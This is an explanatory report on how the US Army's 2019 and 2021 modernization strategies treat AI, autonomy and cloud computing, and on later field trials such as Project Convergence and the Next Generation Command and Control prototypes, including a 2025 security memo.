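# The US Army Modernization Strategies of 2019 and 2021 and Their Treatment of AI

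## What the two strategies are and what they set out to do

The Army Modernization Strategy, published in October 2019 and updated in 2021, is the US Army's public plan for changing how it fights, what it fights with and who serves in it. The aim is an Army that by 2035 can fight a major power, meaning Russia or China, by combining its operations on land with operations at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The plan includes AI and autonomy as technologies that serve this aim, but neither is one of its six equipment priorities. According to Breaking Defense's *Army launches 16 year plan to tackle Russia, China* (2019), the 2019 strategy consisted of 12 public pages, plus roughly 250 pages of implementation plans that the Army did not release.

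### Why Congress and the Army wanted a strategy

The Army spent the years after 2001 mostly fighting insurgents, and its budget for new equipment shrank as those wars wound down. At a U.S. House hearing in the 115th Congress (2017–2018), a lawmaker said Army modernization funding had fallen 74 percent from 2008 through 2015. The lawmaker also repeated the Army vice chief of staff's warning that the service was "outranged, outgunned, and outdated" in some respects. The fall looks steeper when measured from 2008 than it would from an ordinary year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Modernization Strategy* notes that acquisition spending peaked in 2008, partly because the Army was buying mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan. Still, the Army's main weapons were old. The Abrams tank, the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, the Patriot air defense system and the Apache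 and Black Hawk helicopters all entered service between 1979 and 1986, and the Army had been upgrading its equipment instead of replacing it.

In the defense policy bill for fiscal year 2018, Congress asked the Army for a modernization strategy by 30 April 2018. According to *Congress wants Army's modernization strategy* (Defense News, 2017), lawmakers wanted a "comprehensive description" of the future Army that looked past the Pentagon's five-year budget plan and was detailed enough to set priorities and purchase dates. They also wanted the Army to identify programs that it did not need or that performed badly. The Army met the deadline with a report for official use only. *Army delivers comprehensive modernization strategy to Congress* (McBride, 2018) reported that the Army warned in it that uncertain or smaller budgets could derail the effort.

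That first report was mainly about equipment. The 2019 strategy kept the six equipment priorities and added doctrine, units, training and people. Gen. James McConville, then the Army's chief of staff, explained the wider scope in an interview for Defense News' *What risks is the US Army taking to prep for future warfare?* by comparing it to the decade after Vietnam. In those years the Army adopted the AirLand Battle doctrine, opened a national training center, moved to an all-volunteer force and developed the five weapons named above. McConville's model for 2035 included all of these changes, not just new weapons.

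### Army Futures Command and the cross-functional teams

Army Futures Command, the organization that would run the strategy, already existed when the Army published it. The Army had created the command in 2018 to fix four problems, which the Secretary of the Army later listed in *Army Directive 2020-15 (Achieving Persistent Modernization)* (2020): scattered effort, no unity of command, no accountability and an inability to modernize "at speed or scale".

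The command worked through eight cross-functional teams. Each brought together the people who write a weapon's requirements and those who research, buy, test and supply it. The Army expected this to shorten the time between identifying a gap in its capabilities and testing a prototype, with soldiers from ordinary units trying out early versions. Six teams matched the six equipment priorities. The other two worked on satellite-style positioning and timing that an enemy cannot easily jam, and on simulated training. Together, the teams had 31 named programs, called "signature efforts".

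Some in Congress doubted that the new Futures Command was consistent with the law, which gives the assistant secretary of the Army for acquisition a role in planning and funding weapons programs. The Congressional Research Service quotes Senate appropriators who were concerned to learn that the command would direct funding decisions on investment accounts, including science and technology. They also thought the command's new science adviser duplicated an existing post.

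Directive 2020-15, issued in November 2020, partly responded to this kind of confusion. It split the work by how far ahead each organization plans. Futures Command led the design of the force 5 to 15 years out and its development 2 to 7 years out. Forces Command, which prepares units for deployment, led for the period up to three years out. Army Materiel Command took charge of maintaining equipment already in service and disposing of what the Army no longer needed. The acquisition office kept its lead on buying. Futures Command and the acquisition office became jointly responsible for funding basic research and prototypes, and disputes over that money went to the under secretary and the vice chief of staff.

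### Multi-domain operations

The whole plan is meant to support one idea about how to fight. In the Army's analysis, China and Russia would use missiles, air defenses, jamming, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites to keep US forces at a distance and cut them off from allies. The Army calls this "layered stand-off", and it could let an attacker seize territory before anyone could respond.

Multi-domain operations is the Army's concept for breaking the screen. The Army, with the other services, competes with the rival short of war. If war comes, it penetrates the long-range defenses, exploits the openings and then returns to competition on better terms. The U.S. Army's *Army Modernization Strategy* (2019) gives the concept three tenets:

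- **Calibrated force posture** is the mix of troops already in a region, troops who can get there quickly, and access to capabilities that belong to other services, national agencies and allies.
- **Multi-domain formations** are units with the capacity and endurance to act in several domains, where a traditional brigade mostly fights on the ground.
- **Convergence** is the rapid combination of effects from several domains, nearly continuously, with several forms of attack and with spare links between sensors and weapons.

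In an example of convergence, an enemy air defense battery blocks the way. A satellite finds the battery, and a long-range missile hits it while a cyber or jamming team blinds its radar. If the satellite link fails, a drone supplies the location. The Army began building units for such operations, called Multi-Domain Task Forces. They combine cyber, space and information operations with long-range missiles, as the Secretary of the Army explained in a keynote speech, the U.S. Army's *AUSA 2021* (2021).

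In 2019 this was a concept, not yet doctrine, the official guidance from which soldiers train. The Congressional Research Service noted in February 2020 that the services had not agreed on a joint concept of war, and that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps each had their own. This was awkward for the Army because its concept's central tenet needs the other services' sensors and weapons. The Army planned to publish its doctrine in summer 2022, but some of the concept would not be ready to include, Lt. Gen. Scott McKean of Futures Command said in a March 2021 Defense News webinar reported by Defense Daily.

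### The 2019 framework and timeline

The Army divided its modernization into three parts. "How we fight" covers concepts, doctrine, organizations and training. "What we fight with" covers equipment. "Who we are" covers leader education and talent management, which is meant to let the Army place people by their skills and preferences. The Army listed the dependence among the three parts as a risk, because a delay in one program or unit design can disrupt the rest.

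The six equipment priorities come under the second heading:

1. long-range precision fires, meaning artillery and missiles that reach further;
2. next generation combat vehicles, including a Bradley replacement and robotic vehicles;
3. future vertical lift, meaning new helicopters and similar aircraft, some of them without crews;
4. the network that carries data and orders;
5. air and missile defense;
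6. soldier lethality, meaning rifles, night vision and other gear for the individual soldier.

The Heritage Foundation's *Rebuilding America's Military Project*, from August 2019, agreed that long-range fires belonged first among the Army's six priorities but would have moved the network up to second and aircraft down to last, arguing that the concept made no compelling case for Army aviation. Its criticism of the network's fourth place is fair if the plan is meant to join sensors and weapons across domains, though the Army did not say that it had ranked the six.

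The timeline has four periods, counted in fiscal years, which begin on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| Period | What the Army planned |
|---|---|
| FY2020–2022 | Begin fielding the signature efforts, test the concept, start adjusting where forces are based |
| FY2023–2025 | Reorganize units around the new equipment, blend live and simulated training, turn the concept into doctrine |
| FY2026–2028 | Certify the first multi-domain "force package" and begin the next; field the Bradley replacement and a new scout aircraft |
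| FY2029–2035 | Finish certifying the next force package and complete the multi-domain force |

The Army's first end state was to be "capable" of multi-domain operations in a single theater by 2028, as part of a joint force. Its second was to be "ready" for them in several theaters and a range of scenarios by 2035. A force package is the set of units and capabilities a commander would need for such operations.

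The Army did not name the theaters, but it called Russia its current "pacing threat", the rival against which it measures itself, and projected that China would overtake Russia in the middle to long term. The news site Breaking Defense inferred that the first package was for a land war in Europe and the second for a mainly naval war in the western Pacific, where the Army would support the other services with long-range missiles on fortified islands. This reading fits the text well.

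The meaning of "ready" is less clear. The Congressional Research Service asked whether it meant a fully modernized Army or only enough modern units to carry out the concept. The second seems more likely, because the Army could not have fully modernized in time. At the originally planned rate of one brigade a year from 2026, it would still have been replacing Bradleys in 2046.

### The four planning assumptions

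The U.S. Army made the plan conditional on four assumptions, and acknowledged that a change in any of them could alter its approach:

1. The Army's budget stays flat, so that its buying power falls over time.
2. Demand for Army forces stays roughly constant.
3. Research and development matures in time to improve the Army's capabilities significantly by 2035.
4. Rivals' modernization keeps to its estimated course, both in quality and in timing.

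The Congressional Research Service called these assumptions "somewhat optimistic". Lt. Gen. James Pasquarette, who planned the Army's budget as its deputy chief of staff for programs at the time, doubted that a flat budget was a good assumption and believed that the Army had underestimated the long-term cost of its priorities. He added that when budgets fall, the Army tends to protect the size and readiness of today's force and cut the future one, a practice the strategy was meant to end.

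History casts doubt on the second assumption. The Congressional Research Service cited a 2011 speech in which Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, told cadets that since Vietnam the United States had never correctly predicted its next military engagement. The third and fourth assumptions matter most for anything built on AI, because they require guesses about the pace of research at home and abroad over 16 years. In the public text, the Army gave no fallback for research that came late or much earlier than expected.

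### What changed in 2021

The update began with Directive 2020-15, in which the Secretary of the Army gave Futures Command 90 days to revise the strategy so that it dealt more clearly with work outside the cross-functional teams. The directive's examples were sustainment (such as supply and maintenance); intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; and older equipment that the Army would keep after the new systems arrived. The reason is clear from the timeline, since an Army that replaces its vehicles one brigade at a time will go to war with much of its old equipment. The signature efforts also cannot work without fuel, spare parts and information about targets.

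The 2021 edition kept the six priorities but incorporated this work and replaced Russia with China as the pacing threat. If Breaking Defense was right about the two force packages, the change of threat also put first the theater that the 2019 plan had apparently left for the 2030s.

The directive is dated 16 November 2020, so the 90 days ended in mid-February 2021. On 15 March, the date that Military Times' *New Army doctrine coming summer of 2022* (2021) gives for the Defense News webinar, McKean was still describing the update as work in progress, and Defense Daily reported that the Army expected to give details "in the coming weeks". The update therefore came out after mid-March, at least a month late. "Army Multi-Domain Transformation", which the Army released on 23 March and announced in *Army releases information paper on multi-domain transformation* (2021), is a different document,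 but it shares the 2035 goal and is easy to mistake for the updated strategy.

The Army kept the 2028 milestone in its planning. Directive 2020-15 distinguishes a "Waypoint Force of 2028" from an "AimPoint Force of 2035", and in August 2021 the U.S. Army (2021) still described "Waypoint 2028-2029" as a step toward a force ready for multi-domain operations by 2035. The added year suggests a little slack in the schedule. This is evidence of what planners were working toward in 2021, but weaker evidence that the update restated the single-theater goal in its 2019 terms.

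The 2019 edition is subtitled "Investing in the Future." Directive 2020-15 and the Army's October 2019 release page, *Army Modernization Strategy* (U.S. Army, 2019), both cite it by that subtitle. It is less clear whether the 2021 edition has the same subtitle. *The Army's Vision and Strategy*, the U.S. Army's list of its strategies, still included the subtitle in April 2023, two years after the update. But the description beneath it repeats the opening of the 2019 text almost word for word, so the page may have kept its old label.

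Both strategies set 2035 as the target year for their end state. The year 2040, which some accounts attach to them, comes from a separate, later vision of the Army.

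## What the documents say about AI, autonomy, data and human-machine teaming

The public text of the U.S. Army's 2019 strategy mentions AI four times. AI appears first in a list of technologies that China was researching, then in a claim that cloud computing will help the Army make faster decisions, then in a note on a research agreement between Army Futures Command and Carnegie Mellon University, and last as the fifth of nine priority research areas.

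The Army explained what it wanted AI for only in the passage on cloud computing. The AI entry in the research list, "Increasing speed and agility in which we respond to emerging threats", could equally describe other technologies, such as a better radio. None of the 31 signature efforts has AI in its name. But the Army was doing more than these passages suggest. It had already set up an AI task force at Carnegie Mellon, and its unreleased implementation plans may include what is missing from the public text.

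### From cloud computing to faster decisions

Cloud computing means storing data and running software on shared remote servers. The Army called it "the foundation for this entire modernization effort." The word "data" occurs only once in the 2019 text, in this passage, where the Army's reasoning has four steps:

1. Cloud computing gives headquarters and soldiers access to shared data, and gives programmers better tools.
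2. With these in place, the Army can take advantage of machine learning and AI.
3. AI lets the Army "understand, visualize, decide, and direct faster than our competitors".
4. Commanders who can do this will counter an enemy's information operations as well as they counter its forces on the ground.

The Army gave some reason for the beginning and end of this chain. It explained that an open cloud architecture lets information move quickly between central offices and soldiers in the field. In its description of future war, it also argued that decision cycles and reaction times are getting shorter, which would put a slow headquarters at a disadvantage.

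The middle of this chain of reasoning is mostly assumed. Modern AI needs data and computing power, but having both does not guarantee that a system will work on a given military problem. An image classifier trained on exercises in California may do badly against camouflaged launchers on a Pacific island. The strategy relies on its general assumption that research would mature by 2035 to close this gap.

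The claim that AI speeds up decisions has the least support. The four verbs are close to those that Army doctrine uses for a commander's work, so the Army apparently had headquarters in mind more than weapons. But it named no task that AI would take over, no measure of speed and no baseline. These omissions matter because a decision usually has several stages, and speeding up one may not shorten the whole process by much. If a staff needs 20 minutes to find a target in drone video and another 15 to get approval for a strike, software that cuts the search to 2 minutes makes that stage ten times faster but only reduces the total from 35 minutes to 17. If the staff also has to check the software's answer, the gain is smaller still. The Army began testing the claim in field experiments in 2020.

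This passage is also in tension with the Army's own picture of the enemy. Soldiers need a connection to use a remote server, and in 2019 the Army expected layered stand-off to cut such links. *The Army Strategy*, published the previous year, required a network usable in combat where the electromagnetic spectrum is "denied or degraded". The 2019 text does call for spare links between sensors and weapons, and some software can run on computers carried in vehicles. But the Army did not explain what an AI tool would do for a brigade that had lost its connection, when the brigade might need the tool most.

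Later documents treated the chain as settled. The U.S. Army's Digital Transformation Strategy of 2021 reproduced the cloud passage almost word for word. *Army announces new 2022 Cloud Plan* (2022) then said both strategies had "acknowledged" that the cloud is the foundation. This repetition shows that Army offices agreed on the claim, but it is not further evidence that the claim is true.

The earlier *Army Cloud Plan* was more specific in places. It described mastery of cloud computing as a "critical enabler" for using AI in cyberspace warfare, a smaller claim than one about faster command across the whole Army. Its objectives also included fielding software sooner and making data engineering a core skill. Data engineering is the work of collecting, cleaning and organizing data so that programs can use it, and shared storage does little for AI without it.

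### Autonomy and robots

The 2019 strategy's research list has a separate entry for autonomy, described as "Maneuverability and off-road mobility of platforms" (vehicles, aircraft and other carriers of equipment). As worded, the entry covers getting machines across rough ground, but not picking targets, coordinating drone swarms or sorting intelligence reports.

Autonomous off-road driving is still hard because a vehicle has no lane markings to follow and must distinguish tall grass, which it can drive through, from a rock hidden in the grass. This also limits everything else the Army might do with ground robots. If each robot needs its own full-time remote driver, the Army has moved a soldier out of danger but has not freed anyone for other work.

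The Army's earlier plan for robotic and autonomous systems, the *RAS Strategy*, defined autonomy much more broadly, as "the level of independence that humans grant a system", so it can apply to any task and comes in degrees. The plan looked 25 years ahead and named three essential technologies: autonomy, AI and common control, which lets one controller operate different kinds of robots. It also cited the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which said in 2016 that robots could keep people out of harm's way, speed up urgent decisions and carry out missions that humans cannot. The plan's most ambitious objectives had only limited research funding.

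The 2019 line more likely reflects the list's focus on topics for Army laboratories than a retreat from this. Off-road driving was probably the autonomy problem the laboratories most needed to solve, since carmakers were spending heavily on self-driving vehicles for roads.

Human-machine teaming gets about as little space, and the 2019 text does not define it. The Army wrote that its next combat vehicles would "pair with robotic vehicles", and that by 2028 its units would combine "networked manned and unmanned platforms" at every level from the squad up. The names of three signature efforts also refer to robotic or unmanned systems: the Robotic Combat Vehicle, the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle (the Bradley replacement) and Future UAS, or unmanned aircraft systems.

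The IVAS goggles are human-machine teaming only in a weak sense, because they display information and leave the whole task to the soldier. Breaking Defense described them as projecting crosshairs, compass directions and other tactical data over a soldier's view. The Army wanted its soldier equipment to help troops "quickly understand and react to emerging situations", which is the same benefit promised in the cloud passage, but for an individual soldier.

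The U.S. Army had been more explicit in 2018. It wanted combat vehicles to work in "manned, unmanned, and optionally manned teaming" and use "semi-autonomous and autonomous platforms", and it wanted crewed, uncrewed and optionally crewed aircraft for attack, transport and reconnaissance. It also required new weapons to be upgradeable so that it could add robotics and AI "as they mature". This is useful because the pace of AI is hard to predict, and the Army can buy a vehicle now and add better software later. The 2019 text has no such general rule for AI, although one of the aircraft programs, Modular Open Systems Architecture, uses a similar idea.

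In 2018 the Army assumed that research would bring significant improvements by 2028, and in 2019 it moved that date to 2035.

Neither strategy specifies how soldiers and machines should divide the work, including how many robots one soldier should control, who decides to fire a robot's gun, or what a robot should do when it loses contact with its operator. The answers determine how many people and radios a unit of soldiers and robots needs, and the Army planned to start redesigning its units in fiscal year 2023.

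### Testing, reliability and human control

The public text of the 2019 strategy does not discuss how to test AI, how reliable it must be, or how people would keep control of it. For testing in general, the Army wanted soldier trials of early prototypes and continuous experiments, and it accepted that some systems would fail their first demonstration. This approach suits a rifle or a truck, whose faults soldiers can usually see. But a machine learning system can perform well throughout a trial and then fail when the weather, the terrain or the enemy's behavior differs from its training data. Testers have to search deliberately for such conditions and test repeatedly, because each software update can change how the system behaves.

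The Army listed four risks that its plan would create or worsen:

- **Readiness**: money spent on new equipment is not available for today's force.
- **Capability**: many new systems arriving at once would strain supply and training, and delays to one program would upset others.
- **Infrastructure**: bases might not be ready for the new equipment.
- **Budget**: late funding decisions could put off companies and raise costs.

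Capability risk would cover an AI system that arrives late, but nothing on the list of risks would cover one that gives wrong answers. The Army discussed policy mainly to gain permission to act. It wanted a review of the rules on network access, surveillance, and the rapid use of jamming, cyberattacks and lethal strikes.

The Army could reasonably have left the subject to the Defense Department, which already had rules. Directive 3000.09, in force since 2012, required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It required developers to verify the hardware and software and to test weapons under realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. Some kinds of autonomous weapon needed approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Ordinary acquisition rules also required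 operational tests of major systems. In the summary of its AI strategy, released in February 2019, the department had also promised to lead in military ethics and AI safety.

The directive, however, covered only weapons. It exempted unarmed robots, and a program that helps a staff compare plans is not a weapon system. In 2019 the Army stressed faster command more than any other use of AI, and the directive governed that use least. A planning program can still contribute to a bad strike, for example by putting a wrong location at the top of a commander's list.

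In February 2020 the department adopted five broader principles for AI in both combat and non-combat uses. They say AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people must be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Army could not have cited these principles in October 2019, but it could have named reliability as a risk. Although its strategy was only 12 pages long, it covered motor pools and barracks, so there was space to mention reliability.

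### The wording of 2021

Defense Daily reported that Lt. Gen. Thomas Todd, who oversaw acquisition at Futures Command, told a Defense News webinar in March 2021 that the updated strategy would include details on eight research areas. Todd named robotics, autonomy and AI as things that "we must make sure are part of the future Army". The 2019 list had nine areas, so the Army had apparently dropped or merged one, though probably not AI or autonomy, given Todd's emphasis.

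The U.S. Army's *Army Multi-Domain Transformation* (2021), dated the day after the webinar, still includes all nine. It is the chief of staff's paper, not the updated strategy, but it reuses many of the 2019 sentences, so it is a good guide to how the Army's wording was changing that month.

| Subject | October 2019 | March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | "speed and agility in which we respond to emerging threats" | "speed and agility to respond to emerging threats" |
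| Autonomy research | "Maneuverability and off-road mobility of platforms" | The same words |
| Combat vehicles | Able to "pair with robotic vehicles" | Able to "team with robotic vehicles" |
| Command | "understand, visualize, decide, and direct faster than our competitors" | "sense, understand, decide, act, and assess faster and more effectively" than adversaries |
| AI's job in a headquarters | No particular job | To "unburden" commanders and staffs of slow mental work |
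| AI and rivals | An item in the list of Chinese research | One cause of a faster and deadlier battlefield, and a technology that rivals can easily obtain |

The 2021 strategy barely changed the research lines, but it changed the passages on command considerably. It introduced the term "decision dominance" for the state in which commanders go through the steps in the table faster and "more effectively" than the enemy. Adding "more effectively" fixed a weakness in the 2019 claim, which was only about speed. McConville made the same addition in a speech reported in the U.S. Army's *Army continues greatest transformation in the past 40 years, CSA says*, where he predicted that the advantage would go to the side that makes "better decisions faster". The two goals can conflict, because a staff that double-checks an AI system's output will make fewer mistakes but take longer. Neither McConville's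 remark nor the passage on decision dominance includes guidance on how a commander should choose between them.

The U.S. Army also gave AI more specific tasks in its 2021 strategy. AI would take over time-consuming mental tasks so that staffs could concentrate on decisions, and machine learning would help find targets far behind the front. The Army now also wanted to standardize data formats across its systems. The 2019 text had not addressed incompatible formats, which limit the usefulness of shared storage if, for example, two systems record the same tank in different ways.

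The boldest sentence says the Army wanted its systems to be "capable of autonomously interacting across Intelligence, Operations and Fires functions." In practice, intelligence software might find a missile launcher and pass the location to planning software, which would pick an artillery battery and send it the coordinates, all without anyone retyping data. This is a far broader idea of autonomy than the old definition based on off-road driving, which also appears in the paper.

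The sentence does not specify whether a person must approve the shot. The next sentence describes commanders and staffs focusing on "accelerated, optimized decision-making", so the Army seems to have expected people to keep making the decisions. But a commander with only seconds to act on a finished recommendation has less real control than one who has had time to question it. The faster the software works, the more important the design of the approval step becomes, and the passage does not describe that design.

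### The Army of 2040

After the 2035 strategies and before the 2040 vision, the Army described a nearer-term "Army of 2030". It planned to move people and equipment up from brigades to divisions, corps and theater armies, partly so that brigade commanders could focus on the close fight. It expected commercial data analytics to multiply the value of this reorganization by improving "the speed and accuracy" of leaders' decisions. The promise of faster decisions was an old one, but here it also included accuracy.

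In October 2022 Christine Wormuth, the Secretary of the Army, assigned Futures Command to work on the Army of 2040. Gen. James Rainey had just taken over the command, and in February 2023 he shifted its main effort to the new task. The command was also to write a new operating concept to succeed the one on multi-domain operations. Until such a concept came out, the 2040 vision was set out mostly in speeches and assignments, so it is harder to define than the 2019 strategy.

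Its most distinctive idea is the human-machine integrated formation, a unit that the Army designs from the start around both people and robots. Rainey argued that robots rather than soldiers should make first contact with the enemy. For example, as a platoon approaches a defended village, small drones could look over the rooftops while a robotic vehicle drives up the road and draws the first fire. The soldiers would stay under cover, see where the shots come from and decide what to do next.

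In 2019 the Army wrote mostly about pairing one vehicle with another. To design a whole formation, it also has to decide who repairs the robots, who carries the batteries, how much radio traffic the unit can handle and which soldiers give up their old jobs to run the machines. A unit that just adds robots to its existing equipment has more to carry and maintain, and it may fight worse until the Army answers these questions.

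In Rainey's account, AI and robots assist people rather than replace them. Machines do the dangerous work and routine data processing, while soldiers exercise judgment and accept responsibility. This division of labor is clearer than any in the 2018 or 2019 text, but it will be hard to apply in some cases. For example, choosing which of 200 drone images to show a commander looks like routine processing, but it can determine what the commander decides.

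According to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders*, the Army's leaders were still deliberating six years into the modernization plan over how to fully integrate AI and similar technology into the battlefield, and Rainey warned that the Army had to start adapting at once to "fundamental changes to warfare."

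## What field experiments showed about AI-aided command

Field experiments since 2020 provide good evidence for one part of the Army's claim about AI, showing that software can pass a target from a sensor to a gun in seconds when the network works. The evidence that AI helps commanders decide faster or better against an enemy who fights back is much weaker, and most of it comes from the officers and companies that ran the trials.

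### The plans for data and cloud

The Army carried the 2019 claim forward in three plans from its chief information officer. In its October 2021 *Army Digital Transformation Strategy*, it conceded that its digital projects were "siloed", which made it hard to share data across the force. It had 42 separate networks to merge. It also wanted a single identity system that even disconnected units could use and that would limit all users to the data their missions required.

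The October 2022 cloud plan had seven objectives, one of which was to "Accelerate Data-Driven Decisions". By then, the U.S. Army was trying out its cloud with several units, including I Corps and the 82nd Airborne Division.

The U.S. Army's *Army Data Plan*, also from 2022, makes the fullest version of the claim, that the right data at the right time and place will enable "faster and better decisions". It also begins to address how a unit would use data after losing its connection, a problem the Army had passed over in 2019. Units would keep some data on their own computers and choose what to send over a weak link.

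The Army reported the most progress in fields such as finance, logistics and intelligence, where the people who owned the data worked closely with those who made decisions. Data for combat was the most complex, because many commands shared responsibility for it. The Army therefore planned to start with exercises by a few units and extend what worked to the rest of the force.

### Project Convergence 2020

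Project Convergence, the Army's series of large field experiments linking sensors, software and weapons, began at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in August and September 2020. *AFC highlights Project Convergence, latest initiatives* (Olderog, 2021) described the goal as a battlefield management system that uses AI and machine learning. Janes (2020) counted 34 technologies at Yuma. In the scenarios' three phases, the Army broke through enemy defenses, destroyed what remained of them and exploited the gap.

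An attack went roughly like this:

1. **Detection.** Satellites, a Gray Eagle drone and ground sensors looked for targets. For one test, the Army planned to send their data to a site in Washington state and from there to artillery at Yuma, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (2020).
2. **Recognition.** Software called Prometheus flagged possible threats. Operators sometimes sent a drone to confirm them, as C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) reported.
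3. **Display.** The threat appeared automatically on a digital map of friendly and enemy forces, the Tactical Assault Kit.
4. **Recommendation.** An AI program called Firestorm ranked the target's importance, checked for friendly aircraft in the way and recommended the best weapon.
5. **Firing.** The chosen weapon fired. In one phase this was a long-range cannon, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield*.

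Some steps in the chain were still manual. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that soldiers could quickly get satellite images of a specific area on request, but the Army was still developing prototypes to let a ground terminal task a satellite directly.

The reported gain in speed was large, though the figures vary. Before the exercise, Gen. John Murray, who led Army Futures Command, said Army experiments had cut the time from detection to artillery fire to "less than 20 seconds", according to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*. He said the older method took "tens of minutes". The Army then set 20 seconds as the standard for success in the test that ran through Washington state. During the exercise, Breaking Defense quoted Murray as giving a range of 10 to 20 seconds.

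A year later, *Project Convergence* (Murray and Hagner, 2021) reported that a traditional request for artillery fire takes 10 to 20 minutes and that Firestorm had done the job in less than 30 seconds. That is at least 20 times as fast, but a time of 25 seconds, for example, would have missed the Army's own target.

The Army supplied all of these times, and most came from the general whose command ran the exercise. Murray and Hagner did not give the number of attempts, the share that failed or the range of times. It is also unclear whether every time was measured between the same two points.

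The demonstrations followed set scenarios on a test range. Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* described a room full of top officers from all the services watching the first one. The engineers had been on site for five weeks and revised the code every night.

A trial like this is a good way to find out whether equipment can connect at all. A Marine Corps F-35B fighter could not communicate with ground troops when the exercise began. By the end, it could pass targets to ground units and attack targets they had found. Murray and Hagner also reported that Firestorm had moved from level 3 to level 6 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technical maturity, roughly from a laboratory concept to a prototype tested in realistic conditions. Fixing connection problems in the field in weeks rather than months was an achievement.

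A quick shot in a planned scenario is weak evidence of performance in combat, where the enemy jams radios, uses decoys and presents many targets at once. Readers also cannot tell from the published times whether Prometheus found the right target or Firestorm picked the right weapon.

Human approval could become the new bottleneck. If the software produces a recommendation every 30 seconds, an officer who takes two minutes to check each one can review only 30 of the 120 that arrive each hour. Murray and Hagner wrote that Army policy requires a person to make the decision, but they put off the question of how, arguing that "we first need to prove that we can develop the loop".

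### From linking weapons to replacing the command system

The 2021 round brought in the other services. Thompson (2021) reported in *Army’s Project Convergence puts ultramodern warfare tools to the test* that it would include more than 100 technologies and seven scenarios that a joint force might face. One was an AI-enabled attack by mounted troops and another was a reconnaissance mission using AI and autonomy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Project Convergence*. The Army planned to add British and Australian equipment in 2022. The Congressional Research Service reasonably asked whether early lessons from the war in Ukraine had "validated" the findings of the first two rounds, which came from test ranges.

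In 2020 the Army linked a selection of sensors and weapons. The design had changed further by March 2025, when soldiers at Fort Irwin in California tested a new command system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). *Soldiers experiment with Next-Generation C2 at Project Convergence* (Heininger, 2025) called the test a "proof of principle". The Army wanted this single system, which draws on shared data, to replace the separate ones that units use for artillery, supply and airspace.

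The system has four layers. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, gives their functions and the money that the Army requested for them in fiscal year 2026:

| Layer | What it does | Request (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Gives soldiers maps, planning tools and other programs | $215 |
| Data | Supplies common data to the programs, with analytic and AI services | $140 |
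| Infrastructure | Provides storage and computing, with or without the cloud | $1,211 |
| Transport | Moves information by radio, satellite and other links | $1,742 |

AI runs mainly in the data and application layers. Suppose a drone films a column of trucks. The transport layer carries the video to a command post, where computers in the infrastructure layer process it. An AI service in the data layer labels the trucks and records their position in a form that other programs can read. An artillery officer and a supply officer then see the same trucks in different applications.

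The two layers where AI mainly runs accounted for about 11 percent of the $3.3 billion request. AI can still be important to the Army at that share, since software is cheap to copy and a division needs a great many radios. But an AI tool can reach small units only as fast as the hardware does. Joe Welch, who manages the Army's command and control programs, made a similar point in DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), saying that software for higher headquarters is "more straightforward to provide" than the radios and computers needed lower down.

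### The division trials

In 2025 the Army ordered two prototypes. Anduril, a defense technology company, worked with Palantir, Microsoft and others on all four layers of the prototype for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. According to the U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)*, Lockheed Martin supplied a data layer to the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, which ran it on radios and computers from an interim upgrade. The Army could then compare two software options, but the comparison was imperfect because the divisions also had different hardware and missions.

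The 4th Infantry Division began a series of trials called Ivy Sting. In one live-fire exercise in Colorado, crews using the new software fired 26 howitzer missions alongside crews using the older system. Anduril wrote that one team was "struggling with delays" while the other was "firing digitally in seconds", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). This side-by-side test is better designed than the one at Yuma because both groups face the same conditions. But the account comes from Anduril, which is selling the system, and "in seconds" is too vague to show how much time the software saved.

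At the third Ivy Sting, the division met 11 of 13 critical objectives. Its commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, called the testing "massively successful", although a piece of software due in January was not yet ready, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Some lawmakers wanted more proof, and a December 2025 version of the annual defense bill would have held back half of the system's development money, the newspaper reported.

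The most useful assessment came from the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Army's own equipment evaluator. In its report on a trial in January and February 2026, as GAO summarized it, the command found progress in AI applications and in sharing data with allies. It rated the communication links "resilient and effective" but noted that the trial had not stressed them fully. Later tests were to examine how the data layer works with the cloud when an enemy jams or cuts the connection, the case that mattered most for the 2019 strategy's claim about cloud computing.

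In May 2026 the 25th Infantry Division tried the system over a much larger area. DVIDS's *Army and industry align common data baseline* (2026) described a trial that linked sensors, artillery and airspace management across Hawaii, the mainland United States and the Philippines.

### The security memo

The most serious official criticism came early in the trials. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

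Chiulli wrote, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". According to BNN Bloomberg, any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of security clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. One outside application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. ExecutiveGov reported that Chiulli saw a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

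This was nearly the opposite of the Army's 2021 plan to limit all users to the data they needed. The flaws also matter to the claim about faster decisions, because if an intruder can change the recorded position of a target, the software will send the wrong coordinates to a gun as quickly as the right ones.

The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of a process that helped the Army rank and reduce vulnerabilities. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. These replies are plausible for an early prototype, since security reviews are meant to find faults before soldiers depend on the system.

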